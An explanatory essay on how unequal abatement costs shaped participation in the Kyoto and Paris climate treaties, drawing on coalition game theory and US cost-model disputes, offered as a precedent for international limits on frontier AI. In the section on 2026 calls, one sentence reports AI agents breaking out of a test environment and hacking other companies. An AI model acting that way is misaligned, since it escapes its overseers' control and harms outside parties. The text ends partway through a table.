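# Uneven abatement costs and state participation in climate agreements as a precedent for AI pauses

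## What Kyoto, Paris and the proposed limits on AI ask of states

States have promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 and the Paris Agreement of 2015. These promises cost some countries far more than others. A state that runs on coal or depends on oil exports gives up more when it cuts emissions than one with ample hydropower, and governments have joined, refused, left or held out for concessions partly with such differences in mind. Since 2023 researchers, and lately the heads of AI companies, have proposed limits on the development of the most capable AI systems. The burden of these limits would also be uneven, falling hardest on the few countries that build such systems. No treaty sets such limits yet, so predictions of how states would respond to one have to draw on earlier negotiations over shared limits.

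### The climate treaties

Both agreements rest on the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, which 197 countries have ratified, according to *Paris to Kyoto*, a history by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Ratification is the domestic act by which a state that has signed a treaty agrees to be bound by it. The Convention laid down the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every state shares the duty to act on climate but richer states must do more. The industrialised countries and the formerly communist countries of Europe, listed in the Convention's Annex I, were to lead. Even these states had only to adopt climate policies and submit periodic reports.

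The Kyoto Protocol, adopted by delegates from 158 states in December 1997, added numerical limits. Its Annex B set a ceiling on each listed country's emissions for 2008 to 2012, as a percentage of its 1990 emissions. According to *The Kyoto Protocol*, an overview by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC), Annex B bound 37 industrialised and formerly communist countries and the European Union, and their targets averaged a cut of 5 per cent. Developing countries, including China and India, received no target. The annex also lists a target for the United States, but it never took effect. The US government signed the protocol in 1998 but did not ratify it. The Senate had declared in the Byrd-Hagel resolution of 1997 that it would not accept a treaty that spared developing countries.

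The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after 55 states had ratified it. As the encyclopedia entry *Kyoto Protocol* explains, the ratifying industrialised countries also had to account for 55 per cent of the developed world's carbon dioxide emissions. Reaching that share took seven years, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005 with the United States and Australia still outside it.

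Today the protocol has 192 parties, but this is little evidence of willingness to bear costs, since about 150 of them joined without limits on their emissions. The second round of targets drew a smaller response. In Doha in 2012, governments agreed to cut emissions by at least 18 per cent below 1990 levels for 2013 to 2020, with a different set of countries taking part. The amendment needed 144 acceptances and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

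The Paris Agreement dropped the division between states with targets and states without. Every party must submit a nationally determined contribution, a climate pledge that it writes for itself, but the number in the pledge is not binding. The parties aim to keep warming below 2°C, and if possible below 1.5°C, and they review their collective progress every five years. As CFR notes, the first review, in 2023, found the world off track, and even if states fully met their pledges for 2030 and beyond, warming would still be above 2°C by 2100.

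The table compares the commitments of eight large emitters under the two treaties. The Kyoto figures come from Annex B, and the Paris column gives one recent pledge for each emitter.

| State | Kyoto target, 2008–2012, against 1990 | Ratified Kyoto / Paris | Pledge under Paris | Later exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | −7% | never / 2016 | 50–52% below 2005 by 2030, since voided | left Paris in 2020, rejoined in 2021, left again in January 2026 |
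| European Union | −8% | 2002 / 2016 | at least 55% below 1990 by 2030 | none |
| Japan | −6% | 2002 / 2016 | 46% below 2013 by 2030 | none, but took no Kyoto target after 2012 |
| Canada | −6% | 2002 / 2016 | 40–45% below 2005 by 2030 | left Kyoto in 2012 |
| Russia | 0% | 2004 / 2019 | 30% below 1990 by 2030 | none, but took no Kyoto target after 2012 |
| Australia | +8% | 2007 / 2016 | 43% below 2005 by 2030 | none |
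| China | no target | 2002 / 2016 | 7–10% below peak by 2035 | none |
| India | no target | 2002 / 2016 | emissions per unit of GDP 45% below 2005 by 2030 | none |

The United States is the only country to have left the Paris Agreement. In January 2026 it also gave one year's notice that it would leave the 1992 Convention.

### What a cut costs, and who gains from it

Abatement cost is what a country gives up to cut its emissions, usually stated as a share of national income. Marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting one more tonne. One can be high while the other is low. A country full of old, wasteful power stations may cut its first tonnes cheaply but still face a large total cost if its target is deep. An efficient economy may pay a lot per tonne and lose little overall because it has few tonnes to cut. Neither cost can be inferred from the size of the target. Russia's Kyoto target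 of no increase in emissions looks stricter than Australia's limit of an 8 percent increase, but Russian emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy, and the limit was well above anything the country was likely to emit.

Kyoto gave countries two ways to reduce the cost of meeting their emissions limits. Through emissions trading, a country that stays under its limit can sell its unused allowance to a country that exceeds its own. Countries can also use offset credits, which are tradable certificates for emission cuts made by a project, often in a developing country. These cuts are measured against an estimate of what would have happened without the project.

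A cut in emissions benefits every country, whichever one pays for it. If a country suffers one twentieth of the world's climate damage, then $95 of every $100 in damage it pays to prevent would have fallen on other countries. States are therefore tempted to free ride, that is, to benefit from other states' cuts without making their own. According to CFR, the economist William Nordhaus has argued that voluntary accords such as Paris encourage free riding and are bound to fail for that reason.

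### What a limit on AI would restrict

Frontier AI means the most capable AI systems at a given time, and an AI pause is an agreed halt or slowdown in developing more capable ones. Proposals for a pause often include a compute cap, an upper limit on the computation used to train a system. They use computation as a proxy for capability because nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained.

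Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted such a limit article by article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025). The institute is a US non-profit that regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. The agreement would hold until researchers can show that such systems are safe to build, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

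The draft measures computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, and any run above 10²³ FLOP that further trains an existing model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need advance approval and are monitored, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the 10²⁴ limit by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model then near the state of the art, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues compare this limit with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great naval powers scrapped dozens of warships. Exemptions would cover uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

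A cap on training is hard to enforce unless inspectors know where the chips are. The draft therefore requires each state, within 120 days, to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (widely used Nvidia AI chips, about $500,000 for 16 in 2025) into declared facilities open to inspection. Someone training in secret on the largest exempt cluster, running at full speed, would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the forbidden range begins.

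That protection would weaken if research went on as before. The draft cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. To keep the same degree of control, the size at which clusters are monitored would have to fall by two-thirds each year, and after three years even a single H100 would exceed the limit. The draft therefore also prohibits research that advances general AI capabilities, a field with thousands or tens of thousands of capable people by its estimate. This goes further than the climate treaties, which limit emissions but not scientific research.

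The thresholds are the same for every party, rich or poor, but power over them is unequal. An executive council, at first made up only of the United States and China, sets policy by consensus, funds the regular budget and can veto the technical staff. Any training run in the monitored band requires written approval from an American and a Chinese on-site inspector. A laboratory in France or India would need the consent of two foreign governments for work that the agreement permits. Taiwan, where most of the world's AI chips are made, would accept the rules by declaration, as it does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

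The draft seeks to prevent states from free riding by refusing to join. It denies those states AI chips and the machines for making them, and provides for sanctions and, if those fail, action to disrupt their projects. Members receive security and access to computing for permitted uses. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could draw in nearly all other states, but they concede that militarily and economically strong states will join only if it suits their interests. They also acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

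A country's pause cost is what it would lose in income and strategic position by accepting these limits. The authors do not estimate it, but they name its main parts: useful AI that nobody builds, losses to industry and financial markets, secrets that inspections might expose and, for the United States, the loss of its technological lead. A country with no frontier developers and few large clusters would give up much less at the start, and mainly what it might have built later. The authors estimated in 2025 that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

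### The calls of 2026

The proposals that gained most attention in 2026 ask for less. On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. The letter requests US government support for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development, but does not request a slowdown. The signatories describe a problem that would be familiar to climate negotiators, writing that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration (reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

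Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic and one of the signatories, went further in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with employee-like access, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek coordination with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to the proposal for outside evaluators. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that gaining even a year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the direction of the proposals.

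On 30 November Amodei followed with an outline for US legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, lists its elements:

- a risk assessment whenever a company begins to train a new frontier model or deploys one internally
- mandatory testing, with government power to block a release or a training run
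- evaluators embedded in every frontier company
- a "speed limit" on AI systems that improve AI systems
- rules to moderate the pace of progress across the industry

For the speed limit, Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days voluntarily.

The November plan and the institute's draft treat China in opposite ways. Scher and colleagues would have China jointly govern the agreement and would accept the loss of the American lead. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first. He would combine the domestic rules with a block on shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Under his approach, the United States would slow down by a measured amount, and China would bear a burden it never agreed to.

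Companies have already begun to quarrel over unequal costs. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture". He argued that its costs are fixed sums that large laboratories can absorb and makers of small custom models cannot, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which discusses the September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Both objections concern who is ahead when a limit arrives, and states will ask that too, but neither shows that the rules would fail to reduce risk. By early December Congress had passed no new law, and the companies were bound only by a voluntary accord signed at the White House in September.

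Kyoto took force without the United States, then the world's largest emitter, and still operated for the countries that had joined. An AI agreement could hardly work without the United States and China, the two states with the most to give up. If unequal costs shaped who took part in the climate treaties and on what terms, how might they shape participation in an agreement to limit AI?

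## Why states with high costs stay out of a treaty

No authority can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or stop it from leaving. A climate treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning that it lasts only if each member does better by staying than by leaving. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, built two models of such treaties, and in both they achieve little when many countries share the resource. States with high costs have the strongest reason to stay out, and may do so even when the treaty would leave them better off than no treaty.

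### When a treaty is stable

In the standard model each state first decides whether to join. The members then choose the cuts that give them the highest joint payoff, while each outsider considers only itself. In the simplest version a state makes either one cut or none:

payoff of state *i* = *b* × (number of cuts in the world) − *cᵢ* (if *i* makes a cut)

State *i*, acting alone, makes no cut if its abatement cost, *cᵢ*, is greater than *b*, the benefit each state gets from one cut.

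Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, required a coalition to be both profitable and stable. Profitability is the participation condition: each member must get at least as much as it would with no treaty. Stability concerns the choice between being in and being out while others cooperate, and it has two parts. With V(*i*, S) as the payoff of state *i* when S is the set of members, they are:

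- internal stability: V(*i*, S) ≥ V(*i*, S without *i*) for every member, so that no member gains by leaving
- external stability: V(*j*, S) ≥ V(*j*, S with *j*) for every outsider, so that no outsider gains by joining

Suppose all states have the same cost *c* of making cuts, and each state gains *b* from every member's cuts. A coalition of *k* members makes its cuts only if *k* × *b* exceeds *c*. The smallest coalition that meets this condition is stable, because if one member leaves, the rest stop cutting, and the leaver loses *k* × *b* to save *c*. In any larger coalition, the rest keep cutting when one member leaves, so a member leaves because it saves *c* and loses only *b*.

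Suppose there are 200 states, and each state that cuts emissions gives every state a benefit of 3. If a cut costs the state making it 4, two states form a treaty and 198 stay out, although full cooperation would bring every state a net gain of 596. If a cut costs 598, all 200 join, because the cuts would cost the remaining members more than they gained if even one state left, but each state gains only 2. Barrett (1998) proved the general pattern for a game of this kind in *A Theory of International Co-operation*. Depending on the problem, three countries may be too many to sustain cooperation or 200 may be few enough, but the whole world can cooperate only when the gains from doing so are small.

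States can also choose how deeply to cut. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) reports that at most three countries then take part if benefits and costs have the usual linear-quadratic form. Suppose each unit cut gives every state a benefit of 1, and cutting *x* units costs a state *x*²/2. A state on its own cuts 1 unit. A member of a coalition of *k* states cuts *k* units, because the coalition counts the benefit to all its members. A member that leaves cuts only 1 unit, which saves it (*k*² − 1)/2 in costs. It loses a benefit of *k* − 1 from its own smaller cut, and another *k* − 1 because each of the remaining members cuts one unit less. A member therefore does at least as well by staying if 2(*k* − 1) is at least (*k*² − 1)/2, which holds only up to *k* = 3.

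A treaty can keep more members if it requires less of them. If members agree to count only half of the benefit their cuts bring to fellow members, up to five states stay, and if they count a tenth, up to 21 do. At these limits each member cuts 3 units, as in the treaty of three, so the larger treaty cuts more emissions in total. It is still shallow, since 21 states acting in their full joint interest would cut 21 units each. Harstad credits Finus and Maus with the finding that "modesty may pay". Keohane and Victor (2016) describe the climate record in similar terms. In *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, they call the cooperation achieved so far shallow coordination and expect deep cooperation to be much harder to organise.

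Harstad's models, in which states also invest in clean technology over many years, allow larger coalitions. A state that invests shortly before a treaty expires weakens its bargaining position in the next negotiation, because its partners will expect deeper cuts from a state that can make them cheaply. Short agreements therefore discourage investment and hurt everyone. If one state refuses to join, the others may sign only a short agreement, hoping it will join later. The prospect of a short agreement makes refusing less attractive.

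### Four states with unequal costs

When costs differ, the model also shows which states join. In an example with four states, A, B, C and D, each can make one cut, which brings every state a benefit of 3. The cut costs 4 for A, 4 for B, 6.5 for C and 11 for D. Treaty members make whatever cuts raise their joint payoff. For the four states together, every cut is worth making, because each brings a total benefit of 12 and the most expensive costs 11.

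| Members | A (cost 4) | B (cost 4) | C (cost 6.5) | D (cost 11) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 16 |
| A, B, C | 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 9 | 21.5 |
| A, B, C, D | 8 | 8 | 5.5 | 1 | 22.5 |

Only A and B form a stable coalition. Each cut brings the pair a total of 6 and costs 4, so both cut, and each ends with 6 − 4 = 2. If either left, the other would stop cutting and both would have nothing. If C joined, the three members would want it to cut, because its cut would bring them a total of 9 and cost 6.5. But C's own payoff would fall from 6 to 2.5, so it stays out. D would gain nothing by joining A and B, because the three members' combined benefit from its cut would be less than the cost of 11.

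The full treaty passes the participation condition because every state prefers it to no treaty, including D, which would get 1 instead of 0. It fails because D would get 9 by leaving while the others went on cutting. C would leave too, for 6 instead of 5.5. A and B would stay because either one's exit would also end D's cut, which would no longer be worth its cost to the three remaining members. A, for example, would lose the benefit of two cuts, worth 6, to save 4. D's exit would end only its own cut, so D would lose 3 and save 11.

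A side payment (money, allowances or favours given to a state to make joining worthwhile) can bring C in. C needs at least 3.5 to make up the difference between 2.5 and 6. A and B each have 5 in the coalition of three and would have 3 after leaving it, so each can give up at most 2, or 4 together. Any total payment between 3.5 and 4 can therefore satisfy all three.

No payment can keep D in the treaty, because the full coalition yields only 22.5 and would need 27 to give each member what it could get by leaving, which is 6 each for A, B and C and 9 for D. Part of the obstacle is that A, B and C are also tempted to leave. If they could bind themselves to stay, D's cut would be worth 9 to them, and D would make it for a payment of 8. Carraro and Siniscalco found more generally that transfers financed by the members themselves can enlarge a coalition, but only with some form of commitment, and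 that with commitment even all countries may cooperate. Petrakis and Xepapadeas (1993), in *Environmental Consciousness and Moral Hazard in International Agreements to Protect the Environment*, studied when a group of concerned countries that can commit itself is able to finance such payments to less concerned ones.

These results assume that after a state leaves, the remaining members keep making the cuts that still benefit them. If they abandoned the treaty instead, a state that left would get 0, and all four states would stay without any payment. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasted the pessimists on this question, among them Barrett, Carraro and Siniscalco, who expect small coalitions, with the optimists, who draw on classical cooperative game theory and expect all states to join. The threat to abandon the treaty is hard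 to believe in this example, because the other three states would have to give up a joint payoff of 12.5 to punish D.

Minimum participation rules in treaties, such as Kyoto's requirement that 55 states ratify, are a mild form of this threat. Wangler, Altamirano-Cabrera and Weikard (2011), in *The Political Economy of International Environmental Agreements*, report that such a rule brings every country in when models assume the countries are identical. When countries differ, those with enough bargaining power can still stay out and free ride.

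The four states get 21.5 of a possible 22.5 without D's cut, so the refusal of the state with the highest costs does little harm here. An AI pause needs both the United States and China, so a refusal by either would do more harm.

### Pushers and draggers

In the example, every state benefits equally from a cut. In practice, a low-lying island has far more to gain from limits on emissions than a cold inland country. *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy* (Sprinz and Vaahtoranta, 1994) therefore classifies states by their ecological vulnerability and abatement cost. Their later restatement, *National Self-interest* (2002), extends the scheme from negotiation to compliance.

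| Group | Vulnerability | Abatement cost | Expected position in negotiations | Expected compliance if it signs | Expected compliance if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushers | high | low | demand strict rules | full or better | medium to full |
| Intermediates | high | high | between pushers and draggers | medium | low |
| Bystanders | low | low | between pushers and draggers | medium | low |
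| Draggers | low | high | resist strict rules | none to low | none |

A dragger may still sign a treaty to get resources from other members or to influence later negotiations. In those cases, its signature is poor evidence that it will cut emissions.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the scheme on two negotiations of the 1980s. These led to the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and a European agreement to cut by 30 per cent the sulphur emissions that cause acid rain. For ozone, they used skin cancer rates as a sign of vulnerability. For sulphur, they compared acid deposition with what ecosystems can tolerate, and took costs from a model of European power stations and industry. They then used thresholds or averages to class countries as high or low on each measure.

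The predictions largely held for ozone, though two important states did not fit. West Germany ranked as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large reductions by the end of the negotiations. For acid rain, the predictions held only for the pushers, and most countries in the other three groups did little.

Changing costs explain part of this. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and West Germany announced an early phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals after concluding that alternatives were close to commercial use for nearly all purposes. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found more generally that falling costs made countries more willing to accept strict rules, and that countries with clean technology to sell favoured such rules. This makes the theory more plausible but less useful for prediction, because a classification of countries made before the talks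 can be out of date by the end.

Perceptions of vulnerability also change. West Germany reversed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, when Germans learned how badly their forests were damaged. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta therefore added perceived risk to their account, and suggested that China would favour stronger emissions limits if it came to see its low-lying coast as more vulnerable.

The scheme predicted behaviour on climate less well. Rowlands applied it to 24 countries in 1995, using indices of sea-level rise, damage to agriculture and the cost of changing fuels, and found that 11 behaved as predicted. He distinguished three kinds of response, so random guessing would have been right about eight times. Cost had a clearer role in one of the five industrialised countries covered by Kawashima's interviews with experts, published in 1997. Experts in the United States, the only laggard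 of the five, stressed the high cost of cutting carbon dioxide, while experts elsewhere spoke of ecological harm. But political leaders in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan had pushed for cuts regardless of cost or scientific evidence, and pressure from abroad had moved Britain and Japan.

### Free riding or conflict at home

Both theories treat a state as a single actor with a single interest. The acid rain negotiations gave reason to doubt this. Britain's environment department was willing to sign the sulphur agreement, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it. Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within each country between losers, such as coal companies and their workers, and winners, such as makers of clean technology. On this view, a government acts when the supporters of climate policy are strong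 enough at home, whatever other governments do.

Aklin and Mildenberger looked for signs of free riding in quantitative data, archives and interviews with officials. They reasoned that if fear of free riders held governments back, governments would base their climate policies on those of other states and do little until a treaty restrained free riding. They found that governments adopted climate policies with or without such a treaty, and saw little sign that governments waited for one another. They concluded that the evidence for the free-riding model is weak compared with its influence.

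Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard models of collective action imply neither of these predictions, so the evidence cannot count against those models. The four-state example supports their reply. If A's own benefit from a cut were 5 instead of 3, A would cut alone, without a treaty. One state's cut also gives another no reason to match it. However, a theory that fits both action and inaction is hard to test.

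Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, derived a prediction that can fail. A government that counts only the damage to its own population should set a carbon price, a charge on each tonne emitted, equal to

carbon price = population × benefit per person of one more tonne avoided

If states free ride, their carbon prices should rise in proportion to population. Sweden can do almost nothing about the climate by itself, while the United States can spare its own people some of the damage, so Sweden should have a much lower price. Schmidt and colleagues compared carbon prices across countries in 2020, allowing for income, expected climate damage and other differences, and found no sign that larger countries charge more. They suggest that fear of losing industry to competitors, lobbying and weak public support may better explain lax policies.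 The result counts against the simplest version of the free-riding explanation, though carbon prices don't capture subsidies and regulation.

Other tests examine how states respond to one another. If one state's cuts reduce the need for another's, free riding implies that countries do less when others do more. *From Gridlock to Ratchet* (Rowan, 2025) compares the pledges that 112 countries made under the Paris Agreement in 2015 with their updates in 2021. Seventy-three countries strengthened their pledges, 9 kept them and 30 weakened them. Countries whose main trading partners had pledged cuts one percentage point deeper in 2015 later deepened their own by about one point, and pledges also rose among states that belong to the same international organisations. Rowan calls this conditional cooperation, meaning that governments are more willing to act when their partners do.

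Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, found a similar pattern in climate laws from 1990 to 2024. Countries passed more laws after others had done so, and their scores on an index of policy strictness rose with the average score elsewhere. Melnick argues that countries learn from each other, since one that invests in clean energy shows the others that it expects the investment to pay off. Countries still have an incentive to free ride in this model, but learning can outweigh it. Melnick treats the results as correlations, and they could have a common cause. Cheaper solar panels, for instance, would have encouraged governments everywhere at once.

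*Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, a University of Chicago working paper, calculates that the cuts other countries have pledged under Paris are 2.5 to 10.8 times those pledged by the United States. But by the shares that Keohane and Victor give, the rest of the world emits about seven times as much as the United States, so a ratio near seven would mean only that all had pledged in proportion to their emissions. In *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger report experiments in ten large emitting countries on how the public reacts to promises from abroad. Unconditional pledges increased support for ambitious policy in other countries, but promises to act if others acted did not. This is a difficulty for negotiators who hope to trade one country's cuts for another's.

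Evidence on what treaties achieve also gives the free-riding view some support. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties*, an anonymous conference paper, compares emissions in participating countries with a weighted average of countries outside. It finds no detectable effect of Kyoto or Paris, whose participants with commitments were mostly rich democracies likely to cut emissions anyway. It does find a sharp fall in emissions among members of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of potent greenhouse gases used in cooling. The paper attributes this difference to enforcement. The Kigali Amendment can deny benefits to a state that defects, whereas the only way to punish a defector under Kyoto or Paris is to let climate change worsen, which hurts everyone. Trade penalties of this kind had been proposed for climate treaties before.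 Domestic conflict alone would not explain why one design worked better. However, Kigali is only one case, and replacing a few industrial gases costs much less than replacing fossil fuels.

Free riding and domestic politics can also reinforce each other. Wangler and colleagues note that most models of treaty formation assume governments represent the national interest, while real governments answer to voters and lobbies. In some of the models they survey, voters deliberately elect a government that cares less about the environment than the voters themselves do, because it will bargain harder abroad.

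Böhringer and Vogt applied a model of this kind to the Kyoto Protocol in 2004. They assumed that a government can ratify only if the cost is no more than the median voter, who holds the middle position in the range of opinion, is willing to pay. They left out the benefits of a stable climate, which they considered negligible for people then alive. They compared estimated costs with survey answers about willingness to pay and found a particularly wide gap in the United States, which may explain why it withdrew from the protocol.

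## How national abatement costs were estimated and turned into targets

Governments at Kyoto did not know their abatement costs, although the models of treaty membership treat each state's cost as known. They relied on computer models that looked more than ten years ahead, and the results varied widely. In 1998, two US government bodies published estimates of the cost of meeting the American target. One was as low as $7 billion a year and the other as high as $397 billion.

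### From a forecast to a cost

Economists worked in four steps. The American figures below come from the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, and are in tonnes of carbon. One tonne of carbon forms about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

1. Forecast emissions without a treaty. EIA expected American energy use to emit 1,803 million tonnes in 2010, 34 per cent more than in 1990.
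2. Subtract the target. Emissions 7 per cent below the 1990 level would be about 1,250 million tonnes. EIA put the average reduction needed at 542 million tonnes a year, so a 7 per cent cut from 1990 meant a cut of about 30 per cent from the forecast.
3. Read the price off a marginal abatement cost curve. The curve shows how many tonnes firms and households would cut at each carbon price, given that they make any cut that costs less than paying. EIA needed a price of $348 a tonne to reach the target.
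4. Add up the cost of all the cuts. The first tonnes cost almost nothing and the last costs $348. If the curve is a straight line, the total is the area of a triangle: ½ × 542 million × $348 = $94 billion a year.

EIA's *Comparing Cost Estimates for the Kyoto Protocol* gives the same $94 billion by this method and $79 billion from a fuller model of the economy. The curve comes from running a model at many different prices. President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) drew on more than 60 runs of one model for the White House report *The Kyoto Protocol and the President's Policies to Address Climate Change* (1998).

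The triangle is only part of the loss. Weyant and Hill (1999) explain in *Introduction and Overview* that a country must add the cost of emission rights it buys abroad. The full effect on welfare also depends on changes in the oil price, on existing energy taxes and on how the government returns the revenue from a carbon tax.

### Why the same cut costs countries different amounts

Growth in emissions since 1990 made the largest difference between countries. Most models projected that American emissions would be about 30 per cent above their 1990 level by 2010, while the Clinton White House report projected that emissions in the former Soviet Union would not return to their 1990 level before 2020. The same percentage target would therefore have required deep cuts in the United States and none in the former Soviet Union.

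Abatement costs also depended on a country's existing energy efficiency and fuel mix. In 1995 Japan used 0.4 times as much energy per dollar of output as the United States, the European Union 0.6 times and Russia 6.6 times. Japan had already made most of the cheap savings, so further cuts cost more per tonne. Countries that burned coal could switch to gas, but Norway had little to switch because it already made nearly all its electricity from hydropower. Choosing gas for a new power station was also cheaper than closing a coal plant early.

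Trade could raise or lower a country's cost of cutting emissions. According to the IPCC, the UN's scientific panel on climate change, a country that exports carbon-intensive goods can pass some of its costs on to foreign buyers if they can't easily find substitutes. Otherwise, production moves to countries without emissions limits. Cuts in the industrialised world also lower the price of fossil fuels, which hurts countries that export them.

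The triangle in step four shows why an efficient economy can pay a lot per tonne and still lose little income:

loss as a share of income ≈ ½ × carbon price × share of emissions cut × emissions per dollar of income

Japan emitted about 40% as much carbon per dollar of output as the United States. If both countries cut emissions by the same percentage below their forecasts, Japan would lose the same share of income as the United States only if its carbon price were 2.5 times as high.

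The Stanford Energy Modeling Forum, which compares models by running them on the same questions, had 13 teams estimate the cost of the Kyoto targets. The table gives the range of their results for 2010, as the IPCC reported them, with the median in brackets. Not every team reported every figure.

| | United States | Western Europe | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon price without trading (1990 dollars per tonne of carbon) | 76–410 (188) | 20–966 (218) | 97–1,074 (357) |
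| Carbon price with trading among industrialised countries | 14–224 (70) | same price | same price |
| Loss of GDP without trading (%) | 0.4–2.0 (1.4) | 0.3–2.1 (0.9) | 0.2–1.9 (0.8) |
| Loss of GDP with trading (%) | 0.2–1.0 (0.5) | 0.1–0.8 (0.4) | 0.1–0.5 (0.2) |

Japan's carbon price without emissions trading was higher than the US price in all ten models that covered both countries, but Japan's GDP loss was smaller in five of the seven models that reported losses for both. Trading reduced costs because countries where cuts were expensive could pay for cheaper cuts elsewhere, and because Russia would have surplus allowances to sell.

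The models' results differed mainly because the models differed on how fast emissions would grow without a treaty, how strongly energy use would respond to prices, and how quickly countries could replace power stations and machinery. Weyant and Hill argue that much of the uncertainty is real and the models only make it visible, so they warn against attributing the wide range of results to the modellers' ignorance.

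### The American dispute of 1998

The two US estimates differed mainly because they measured different things. *Climate Change* (2004), a report by GAO, the audit office of Congress, compares their assumptions. Its figures, in 1992 dollars, can be used to break the gap into steps.

| Estimate for 2010 | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|
| CEA, trading that includes key developing countries | $7–12 billion |
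| CEA, trading among industrialised countries only | $23–26 billion |
| CEA, no trading | $54–60 billion |
| EIA, no trading, lasting loss only | $72 billion |
| EIA, no trading, with adjustment costs | $397 billion |

With the same assumption about trading and the same measure of cost, the EIA and CEA estimates differed by $12 billion to $18 billion. EIA assumed slightly faster economic growth, 2.3 per cent a year against CEA's 2.1, which meant higher emissions and a deeper cut. Adjustment costs, such as the temporary unemployment that follows a sharp rise in energy prices, made by far the largest difference, at $325 billion. CEA's model left them out because it assumed full employment.

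The six models that EIA compared differed less on the lasting loss than on the total fall in GDP. Five of them estimated the lasting loss, with results between $60 billion and $94 billion in 1996 dollars. Estimates of the total fall in GDP ranged from about $100 billion to $437 billion. EIA projected that the GDP loss would shrink from 4.2 per cent in 2010 to 0.8 per cent by 2020 as the economy adjusted. The IPCC notes that EIA assumed a five-year delay before people responded, which made the adjustment more abrupt.

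Both headline figures were based on terms that differed from the treaty governments had adopted. CEA assumed that key developing countries would accept limits at their forecast emissions and join the trading system, though none had agreed to do so. Weyant and Hill report that virtually all the modelling teams were uncomfortable treating full global trading as a realistic outcome. EIA's highest figure assumed no trading and no credit for forests, both of which the protocol allowed. Leaving out adjustment costs was also a serious flaw, since the one fully macroeconomic model in the Stanford study showed that they could be large.

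Each side used the cost estimate that suited it. In 2002 the chairman of the White House Council on Environmental Quality told a Senate committee that Kyoto would have cost "up to $400 billion", a figure GAO traced to the highest of EIA's six scenarios. The Heritage Foundation's *The Department of Energy's Report on the Impact of Kyoto* called the EIA study a "knockout punch" to the administration's claims, while the Alliance to Save Energy's *EIA Report Steering Policy Makers Wrong* (1998) criticised it for neglecting energy efficiency. VanDoren, of the libertarian Cato Institute, objected that CEA's cost estimate was low only because the United States would make few of the cuts itself.

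The low estimate was easier to attack because the analysis behind it was kept secret. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, a member complained that White House lawyers had refused to give Congress copies. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Kyoto's costs*, the consultant David Montgomery tried to reconstruct the analysis from known details and concluded that the true cost could be ten times higher. Industry groups had helped pay for his firm's modelling.

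### How costs entered the targets

The EU went to Kyoto seeking a 15 per cent cut in three gases, but delegates agreed on different targets for different countries, covering six gases.

| Limit for 2008–2012, against 1990 | States |
|---|---|
| −8% | the EU's 15 members jointly, Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Estonia, Latvia, Liechtenstein, Lithuania, Monaco, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Switzerland |
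| −7% | United States |
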